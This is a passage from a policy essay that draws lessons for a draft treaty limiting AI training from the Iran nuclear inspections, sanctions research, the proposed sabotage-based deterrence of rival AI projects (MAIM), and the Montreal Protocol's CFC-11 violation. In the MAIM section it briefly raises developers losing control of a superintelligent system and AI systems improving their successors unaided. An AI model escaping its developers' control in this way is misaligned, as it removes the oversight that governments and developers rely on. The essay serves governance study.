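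Iran says it will not readmit inspectors to the bombed sites until the war has ended for good. Its deputy foreign minister suggested that the IAEA's request was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks, which in both 2025 and 2026 followed findings by the IAEA. These objections may be partly an excuse, but any state that expects an inspection report to be used as a list of targets has a reason to keep inspectors out. The draft AI treaty could have the same problem, because its members receive the inspectors' information and may attack on their own.

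American rewards for informants have added to the suspicion. The US State Department has offered $20 million and possible relocation for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran replied that the offer could tempt IAEA inspectors to spy for the US, and Grossi had to promise Iran in writing that his agency would protect confidential information. A government or treaty body that pays informants should probably exclude its inspectors from the rewards and say so publicly.

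The diplomatic response has been slow. The IAEA began investigating the undeclared sites in 2018 and took about seven years to formally find Iran non-compliant. The board then put off referring Iran to the Security Council three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), before doing so on September 9, 2026, by 23 votes to 3. Russia and China voted against. Because both have a veto on the Council, Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility", quoted in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

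### Why compliance has to pay

A threat changes behaviour only if the target can avoid the punishment by complying. For companies and criminals, it was reasonable to assume that the innocent are rarely punished. Between hostile states that assumption is weaker, and the condition for deterrence becomes

(p₁ − p₂) × F > G

where p₁ is the chance of punishment for a state that cheats and p₂ is the chance for one that complies. F and G are still the penalty and the gain. If a government expects a 60 percent chance of attack when it cheats and a 40 percent chance when it doesn't, only the difference of 20 percent deters it.

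Iran had reasons to think p₂ was high. The United States had restored its sanctions in 2018 while Iran was keeping to the 2015 deal. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* argues that President Trump had probably decided on war by the end of the third round of talks in early 2026, and that the American threat assessment published that March did not indicate that Iran had decided to build a bomb. The American demands had also grown, and a state is less likely to comply when it has to give up more to avoid punishment. Defense News' *Iran-US nuclear talks may fail due to both nations’ red lines* reports that the United States wanted Iran to limit its missiles, stop supporting armed groups abroad and give up even the low-level enrichment that the deal had allowed.

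Iran may now leave the NPT, as North Korea did. Bills to withdraw are registered in its parliament, and the head of the parliament's security committee says members could pass one very quickly if the leadership decided to leave (Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО*).

Other governments can see that North Korea finished its bomb and has not been attacked, while Iran stopped short of one and was attacked twice. The comparison is imperfect, because North Korea could threaten Seoul long before it had nuclear weapons. But if governments conclude that the risk of attack is highest just before a project succeeds, they will try to get through that stage quickly and in secret. A government close to building superintelligence would have the same incentive.

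### What research on sanctions finds

Iran and North Korea are too few cases to show how often sanctions work. In the best-known count, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) judged 34 percent of about 200 sanctions episodes since the First World War at least partly successful. They scored each episode from 1 to 4 for how far the target did what the sanctioning country wanted and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success.

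The 2015 Iran deal shows how much these scores depend on judgement. Someone who scores both the result and the contribution of sanctions as 3 multiplies them to get 9, which counts as a success. Someone who thinks Iran signed mainly because the United States had accepted some enrichment might score the contribution as 2, which gives 6, a failure.

Robert Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reviewed an earlier version of the data, which had 115 episodes and 40 successes. He concluded that the use or threat of force, rather than sanctions, had settled 18 of the 40. In eight others he found no evidence that the target had given in, six were not economic sanctions as he defined them, and three were unclear. That left five successes, or about 4 percent of the 115 episodes. Kimberly Elliott, who had helped to compile the data, replied that his definition was too narrow.

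Much of this disagreement is about whether sanctions or the threat of force made the target give in. A government that only wants a training run stopped may not care which one worked. The difference matters when force is too dangerous to use, as it probably would be against a nuclear power. Pape's low figure may then be closer to what sanctions could achieve alone.

Sanctions also succeed less often when they demand more. In the count by Hufbauer and colleagues, they succeeded about half the time when the goal was a modest change of policy and about 30 percent of the time when it was a major change or a weaker military. A demand that a government give up a project it believes will decide the balance of power would be among the largest ever made.

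These figures leave out governments that gave in before any sanctions began. Suppose 100 governments consider breaking a rule. The threat of sanctions persuades 60 to obey, and of the 40 that go ahead, 10 back down after sanctions start. A study of imposed sanctions would report a 25 percent success rate, although the policy worked in 70 of the 100 cases. The 40 that went ahead cared most about the goal or had the least to lose, so few of them would be expected to give in later. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), Daniel Drezner found that most of the American successes he studied came at the threat stage.

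Nicholas Miller found a similar pattern for nuclear weapons in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). From the late 1970s, American law made it credible that the United States would punish countries that sought the bomb. Miller argues that this deterred states that depended on American trade or protection, so those that still started weapons programmes were mostly isolated ones with little to lose. Sanctions on them usually failed, which made the policy look less effective than it was.

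Friendly countries are also more likely to give in once a dispute has begun. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on it for their defence, to give up secret weapons work. Drezner explained the difference in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999). A rival expects more disputes and fears that a concession now will weaken it in the next one, while an ally has less reason to worry about this. Governments therefore use sanctions most readily against the countries least likely to give in.

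This evidence suggests that penalties for breaking a training limit should be agreed and announced in advance. They could work well on the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which are essential to the chip supply chain and have close ties to the United States. They would work much less well on China, and it is hard to see who could impose effective sanctions on the United States. Both countries would need other reasons to want the limit.

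### Limits set by breakout time

An AI treaty could borrow the Iran deal's method of setting limits. Most proposals look for a level of capability or computation that is still safe and put the limit there. A limit based on breakout time has to be lower, so that a violator who starts from the permitted position still needs a long time to reach the danger. The condition is

breakout time > time to detect + time to decide + time to stop the violator

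If detection takes six months, a decision three months and action another three, the breakout time has to exceed a year. Some supporters of the method want two or three years because AI progress is hard to predict, and a three-year estimate could be three times too long and still leave a year. Even three years might be too short if institutions are as slow as the IAEA's board, which took 15 months just to refer Iran to the Security Council.

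One way to lengthen the breakout time is to reduce the number of chips that a possible violator could turn to training. If the dangerous run needs F operations and each H100 performs s operations per second, the largest stock that keeps the breakout time at T is

N = F ÷ (s × T)

With s at 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, 40 percent of an H100's rated speed, the results are:

| Size of the dangerous run | H100s for a one-year breakout time | H100s for a three-year breakout time |
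|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 7,900 | 2,600 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 79,000 | 26,000 |

These numbers, like the draft treaty's registration threshold, would have to fall as algorithms improved. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the one-year allowance for 10^27 FLOP would drop from 79,000 chips to 8,800 after two years.

The other way is to restrict the models that people start from. AI systems now help to develop their successors, so the last part of the journey may go faster than the first. Suppose progress is proportional to the capability already reached, with a growth rate of k per year. The highest permitted capability, as a share of the dangerous level, is then

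e^(−kT)

If k is 0.5, a two-year breakout time allows models at 37 percent of the dangerous level, and a three-year one allows 22 percent. Nobody has a scale for measuring these percentages, so the formula is only an illustration. But it shows why a treaty might have to make owners destroy today's best models, if those were already above the permitted level. Everyone would then be back to the level of the best published models, which people have already copied.

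### Where AI differs from uranium

A bomb-maker with enough weapons-grade uranium still needs months or longer to build a weapon, which gives other countries more time to respond. A trained model is usable almost at once. Training a model can also take much less time than the whole process of developing a bomb. North Korea took 45 months from leaving the NPT to its first test, while a state with 100,000 H100s could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in less than ten months.

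A late response is even less useful against AI because models can be copied. Each nuclear weapon needs its own uranium, so bombing an enrichment plant limits how many a country can build. But destroying a data centre would not remove a trained model already stored on disks in another city.

Iran could also give up most of its centrifuges at little economic cost, because it had one working nuclear power plant and Russia supplied the fuel. AI chips, by contrast, run services that millions of people and businesses use every day. By Epoch AI's estimates, the United States has about 11 million H100-equivalents. One percent of them could perform 10^27 FLOP in about eight and a half months. To give the United States a one-year breakout time for a training run of that size, a treaty would have to remove or reliably monitor more than 99 percent of its chips. Inference-only chips would help, because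 they could keep serving customers without shortening the breakout time much.

The Iran deal's negotiators also knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence. The FLOP needed also fall each year as algorithms improve, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't.

In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, the international relations researcher Muhammad Amir argues that governments can copy the declared thresholds and crisis channels of nuclear arms control for AI, but not its power to force compliance. He says a nuclear weapons programme needs rare materials and visible facilities, while AI depends on data, algorithms, computing power and talent that are spread across the world economy. He is right about data and ideas but overstates the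 case for computing power. The largest training runs still need conspicuous buildings and chips from very few suppliers, whereas centrifuge parts are available from several countries. His argument is much stronger for small runs than for the largest ones.

### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

States may act against rival AI projects without waiting for a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that great powers would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

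*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) sets out the argument and answers its critics. If only one state had superintelligence, it could develop new weapons so quickly that it might dominate all other states and even make their nuclear forces useless. Its rivals could not rely on its promises, so they would treat a project to build superintelligence as a threat to their survival. They would also have reason to fear that the developers would lose control of the system. And they could probably disrupt the project, since large data centres are hard to hide or protect and most AI companies have weak security.

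Besides predicting how frightened governments would behave, Hendrycks and Khoja recommend that governments make these threats orderly. Each should tell the others which activities would provoke it and how its responses would escalate. Hendrycks and Khoja mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research by themselves and rapidly improve their successors. Governments should also open their projects to some inspection and avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals panic. In time, these arrangements could develop into a treaty with proper verification.

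Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, while a state practising MAIM would act beforehand to stop the project. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore say that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out the sabotage. A company that expects its training run to fail has less reason to start it, even if it doesn't know who would sabotage it.

### Whether losing the project is enough to deter

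Several critics object that sabotage costs the victim little more than obeying would. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, point out that a state loses its AI programme either way, so it may as well try. David Abecassis, one of the researchers behind the draft treaty, makes a similar argument. A simple calculation shows when they are right. Let V be the value of success, C the cost of the project, q the chance that rivals stop it, and S any further damage they do. The attempt is not worth making if

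q > (V − C) ÷ (V + S)

If success is worth $1 trillion, the project costs $100 billion and there is no further damage, rivals need a 90 percent chance of stopping it. If they would also do $400 billion of damage to the rest of the economy, a 64 percent chance is enough. A leader who thinks national survival depends on winning would value success much more highly, and rivals would then need a chance close to 100 percent.

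Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threats would be useful even if they failed to deter. A determined government would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and its refusal to negotiate would show others what it intended. In the formula, protection that raised the project's cost from $100 billion to $300 billion would lower the chance of being stopped needed to deter the government from 90 to 70 percent. But the protection would also make the project harder to stop, so the government might still benefit.

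### Detection and unclear thresholds

A government can only threaten a project it can see. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, lists limited visibility among the features that make MAIM weaker than nuclear deterrence, along with unclear red lines and doubts about who attacked whom. Jason Ross Arnold adds that a sudden jump in capability could catch other states by surprise. For a threat to deter, spies would have to find out whether a company's AI systems had started doing research by themselves, which may look the same from a satellite as answering customers' questions.

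Abecassis argues that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years, which would leave plenty of time, and that governments could agree on an earlier red line if waiting for a recursion proved too late. Their reply depends on a forecast that nobody can yet check. An earlier red line would be safer, but it would also cover more ordinary research and give states more occasions to accuse each other.

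The reply to the objection that such threats are vague is stronger. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never defined "sufficiently", and no rival has tested where the line is. Governments can also clarify their threats through talks and small early responses. This works best when both sides roughly agree on what would be outrageous, as they do about a nationwide blackout but not yet about training an AI model. A limit in FLOP would be clearer, though a poorer measure of the danger.

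### Escalation

Rehman and colleagues also worry that a government might attack too early because of bad intelligence. The risk accumulates. If the United States and China each had a 3 percent chance per year of making such a mistake, the chance of at least one in ten years would be

1 − 0.97^20 = 46 percent

Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but attribute it to the race for superintelligence, which they think would provoke such attacks with or without their proposal. In that case, clear rules and shared information would reduce mistakes. This is a fair reply if governments would otherwise attack each other anyway, but it is much weaker if they would mostly have ignored each other's projects, because promoting MAIM would then encourage attacks that nobody had planned.

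*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) offers some support for their view. It treats a regime of threatened sabotage as a possible default and says it could be stable if each side had visibility into the other's projects and the ability to disrupt them. Governments could deliberately increase both. But a country would then have to leave its most valuable projects open to attack by its main rival while protecting them from thieves and terrorists, and few defence ministries would willingly accept that.

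Better security at AI projects could also make the arrangement more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers what would happen if these projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage. The only remaining threat would be a missile strike, so a government that detected a forbidden project would have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. When they wrote this in September 2025, the United States had bombed Iran once. Inspectors now know far less about Iran's uranium than they did before those first strikes, although Hendrycks and Khoja expected deterrence to make states more transparent. A second war has not produced an agreement. Iran may be an unfair test, since it could not threaten its attackers' programmes in return and had no say in the rules. But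 the United States and Israel could bomb Iran without fearing nuclear retaliation, whereas the United States or China would risk it by attacking the other's data centres.

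## The ozone treaty: trade bans on non-members and a hidden violation

For nearly forty years, governments have mostly kept to a worldwide limit on a profitable group of products, without military strikes on factories to enforce it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. The treaty has 198 parties, according to VnEconomy's *Thông điệp của Giám đốc Chương trình Môi trường Liên hợp quốc* (2026), and they have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

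### Trade as a reason to join

A country outside the treaty could have kept making CFCs and sold them to everyone else, and factories could have moved there to escape the rules. The negotiators restricted trade to prevent this. Under *Article 4*, as published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), members have had to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members since January 1990 and exports to them since January 1993. Members also had to list products containing these chemicals and stop importing those products from non-members. They must discourage exports to non-members of the technology for making or using the chemicals, and may not give new subsidies for such exports.

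A simple condition shows why these rules attract members. A country does better by joining when

m × T > C

where T is what its trade in these goods is worth each year, m is the share of that trade that it does with members, and C is the yearly cost of giving up the chemicals. Suppose the trade is worth $100 million to each of several countries, and the founding members account for 25 percent of it. Staying out costs each country $25 million, so those that can switch for less will join. If that raises the members' share to 50 percent, staying out costs $50 million and more countries have a reason to join. The ban also gets cheaper for the members, who have fewer outside customers to lose. But if the founders had accounted for only 5 percent of the trade, the process might never have started.

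Two details of Article 4 make the ban more flexible. A non-member can still trade if it has supplied data to prove that it is obeying the limits and the members decide that it is. A country that joined the treaty but rejected the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-member for that chemical only.

It is hard to say how much of the treaty's success comes from the trade ban. China joined in 1991, soon after the import ban took effect but also a year after the members agreed to create a fund for poorer countries.

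### Help before punishment

Developing countries had 10 to 15 more years than rich ones to comply, and rich countries pay into a Multilateral Fund that helps developing countries switch away from ozone-depleting substances. China is both the largest producer of these substances and the fund's largest beneficiary (Yang 2024, *China’s enforcement of international environmental agreements*).

The fund had a record $965 million for 2024–2026. The members agreed on $695 million for the next three years, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). That is 28 percent less. It is also little more than half of what the work needs by the lowest main estimate of the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group.

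The treaty's procedure for violations also starts with help. A government that expects to miss a deadline can report itself, and a committee of ten members tries to agree on a plan with it. The full meeting of members can then offer aid in the form of money, technology and training, issue a caution, or suspend the country's rights under the treaty, including the rights to trade and receive aid. In 1995 Russia said it could not stop making CFCs on time. The other members restricted its exports and supported aid for the transition, and Russia stopped producing CFCs in 2000.

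A government that expects help has less reason to hide a problem. This approach suits governments that want to comply but can't, and does little to stop one that has decided to cheat.

### A gas that should have been disappearing

CFC-11 was mainly used to make insulating foam. Reported production had been close to zero since 2006, and the treaty required all countries to stop by 2010. Old foam would keep leaking the gas for decades, but the leaks should have shrunk each year.

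*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, May 2018) reported that the decline in CFC-11 had slowed. The gas's concentration had fallen by about 0.85 percent a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only about 0.4 percent a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017.

Scientists can work out emissions from the concentration because they know roughly how fast the gas breaks down. Its average lifetime in the air is about 57.5 years, so if all emissions stopped, about 1/57.5 of it would disappear each year. Any slower decline means that someone is adding more:

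emissions = amount in the air × (1/57.5 − yearly rate of decline)

The atmosphere held roughly 5,400 gigagrams in 2016 (a gigagram is 1,000 tonnes). With a decline of 0.4 percent, the formula gives about 72 gigagrams a year. Montzka and colleagues' more careful model gave 67 ± 3 gigagrams a year for 2014–2016, compared with 54 ± 3 for 2002–2012. That is an increase of 13 ± 5 gigagrams a year, or 25 ± 13 percent.

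Montzka and colleagues considered explanations other than new production. Changing winds in the upper atmosphere could account for up to half of the apparent increase, but not for the 50 percent growth in the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres. For old foam to be the source, it would have had to start leaking twice as fast, which seemed improbable. From 2013 on, the gas also arrived at an observatory in Hawaii together with other industrial chemicals from eastern Asia. They concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 and not reporting it.

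### Tracing it to eastern China

To find out who was using CFC-11, the EIA contacted Chinese foam makers and tested samples. More than 85 percent of the companies it surveyed confirmed using the gas, according to the EIA's *Unexpected CFC-11 Emissions*. The EIA thought stricter building standards and a phase-out of the usual substitute had raised the substitute's price, leading small companies to secretly return to CFC-11. At a treaty meeting in July 2018, China's delegation called the accusations baseless. By then, Chinese inspectors had followed up on 19 companies. They had found no evidence against nine, and the other ten cases were still open.

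*Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, May 2019) provided stronger evidence. It combined wind models with measurements from stations on a South Korean and a Japanese island, close enough to China to detect separate plumes of pollution, to estimate where the gas had come from. Annual emissions from eastern China were about 7 gigagrams higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. The treaty's scientific panel later put the increase at 7 ± 4 gigagrams a year, or 60 ± 40 percent of the global rise, in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021). Few other regions have stations like these, and nobody has located the source of the rest of the global rise.

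### Raids, inspections and the fall in emissions

Chinese officials had already begun raids. Their own account, *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), circulated by UNEP, describes three secret plants:

| Plant | Date | CFC-11 found | Raw material found | Suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind a seafood workshop in Liaoning | July 2018 | None reported | 145 tonnes | One surrendered, one at large |
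| Idle machine works in Henan | July 2018 | 29.9 tonnes | 32.6 tonnes | Five on bail |
| Idle resin factory workshop in Henan | May 2019 | 13 tonnes | About 70 tonnes | Two arrested, two at large |

The cases were still open when China reported them in October 2019. In the autumn of 2018, inspectors also visited 1,172 companies and tested products from 394. They fined six companies a total of 1.4 million yuan, an average of roughly $33,000 each. In the summer of 2019, they visited another 656 companies and sent suspicious samples from 37 of them to laboratories.

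The officials also targeted the raw material, carbon tetrachloride. Only 16 Chinese companies produced it, as a by-product, and from June 2019 inspectors were at these companies every day. Meters that automatically report production became compulsory in 2020. A group of chemical companies offered rewards of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for tips.

Global CFC-11 emissions then fell by 18 ± 6 gigagrams, or 26 ± 9 percent, between 2018 and 2019, according to Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2021) in *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019*. A companion paper, *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021), found that emissions from eastern China had returned to their earlier level.

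| CFC-11 emissions (gigagrams a year) | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | About 7 |
| 2014–2017 | About 70 | About 15 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5.0 ± 1.0 |

It is less clear why emissions fell. The 43 tonnes of CFC-11 that inspectors found equal about two days of eastern China's extra emissions. Montzka and colleagues estimate that unreported production was 25 to 100 gigagrams a year, so the raids either missed most of it or came after other plants had closed. The fines were also too small to deter many people. If six of the 394 companies tested were punished, the average fine per company tested was about $500. The permanent checks on raw material began a year after emissions seem to have started falling. Montzka and colleagues credit stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere, probably correctly, but publicity and the fear of criminal charges may have done more than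 the fines.

The damage was limited. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the extra emissions delayed the ozone layer's recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years, although new foam containing the gas will keep leaking it.

### Companies broke the rules, but the state had to stop them

Small companies committed this violation, and there is no public evidence that the Chinese government approved of it. But the treaty binds governments, and China had promised to end production, so it was responsible for finding the companies and closing them down.

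China's regulators had focused on the wrong part of the industry. According to Yang, they frequently inspected the roughly 50 companies that made ozone-depleting substances legally under quotas, but inspected the many small foam companies much less. The foam companies used CFC-11 already mixed with other ingredients, so inspectors could detect it only with a test. Nobody had expected the gas to return, so officials lacked the equipment, procedures and suitable penalties. In November 2018, China told the other members that its monitoring was "extremely weak".

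The other members never formally blamed or penalised China. In UNEP's *Decision XXX/3*, they expressed "serious concern" and asked for a scientific report. But they had some informal leverage because China was the fund's main beneficiary. Japan said it might be difficult to keep supporting the fund at its current level if developing countries were still producing the gas.

CIRES, an American research institute that took part in the measurements, called this the first known substantive violation of the treaty. There may be another involving a different gas, HFC-23. Measurements of it do not match what governments report, and China is again under suspicion. KT Press says the discrepancy was still causing concern in November 2026.

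### Where the comparison with AI fails

CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere, so scientists in Hawaii could detect a violation in Asia without anyone's permission. A training run leaves no such trace beyond its own site.

Even with this advantage, detection was slow. Emissions began to rise in 2013, but the first paper reporting the rise didn't appear until May 2018. Someone could complete about 20 consecutive 90-day training runs in that time. The ozone layer could tolerate the delay because each tonne of gas does a little damage, and stopping late still prevents most of it. If a single forbidden model could cause a catastrophe, stopping later models would not prevent it.

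Manufacturers also had substitutes for CFCs that did nearly the same job. Under a training limit, a hospital or a bank could probably manage with existing models, but a government that wants superintelligence would have no legal substitute for it. When the legal substitute for CFCs became expensive, some foam makers went back to the banned gas. Similarly, if monitored computing became scarce or expensive, more owners would be tempted to keep unregistered chips.

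The gain from cheating was also small. If CFC-11 saved its users $1 per kilogram, 100 gigagrams a year would have saved the whole industry $100 million a year, too little for a country of China's size to risk a serious dispute over, so China could crack down without giving up much. A government that expects its leading AI company to decide the balance of power would be much more reluctant to crack down.

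### Chips reserved for members

The trade ban is the part of the ozone treaty that would transfer best to AI, and the draft AI treaty already has a version of it. In one respect it should work better for AI, because a non-member could make its own CFCs but could not easily make its own advanced AI chips. CFCs are simple enough to make in a workshop behind a seafood business. If the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan all joined, m in the formula would be close to 1 from the first day for any country that imports its chips. Besides giving outsiders a reason to join, the ban would make it harder for them to break the limit.

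It depends on those few countries, however. A chip ban would have little effect without the United States, because American companies design most AI chips. China is the main country that could withstand one, as it has withstood American export controls.

Both exceptions in Article 4 could also be useful in a treaty limiting AI training. A country that refused to join for political reasons could still buy chips if it admitted inspectors and kept to the limit. If members later lowered the limit to keep up with better algorithms, a country that rejected the change could lose access to new chips without being expelled from the treaty.

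A ban on AI services from non-members would be harder to base on the ozone treaty. For goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, the treaty provided for a ban only if members judged it feasible. Customs officers can test foam for CFCs, but they can't tell from a finished circuit board whether its maker cleaned it with CFCs. Similarly, a customer who uses an AI model over the internet can't tell how many FLOP went into its training.

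China's checks on raw material support the case for controlling chip factories. Inspectors could watch 16 suppliers every day, which they could never have done with more than a thousand foam companies. But CFC makers need fresh raw material for every batch, while an AI chip can be used for years.

Paying for compliance with AI limits would be much more expensive than under the ozone treaty. Buying 1 percent of the world's 15.7 million H100-equivalents at $25,000 each would cost $3.9 billion, more than five times the ozone fund's new three-year budget. A fund could concentrate on poorer members, paying for their inspectors and giving their researchers time on monitored chips. It could also encourage governments to report illegal sites they discovered on their territory and ask for help, as long as they had not been running the sites themselves.
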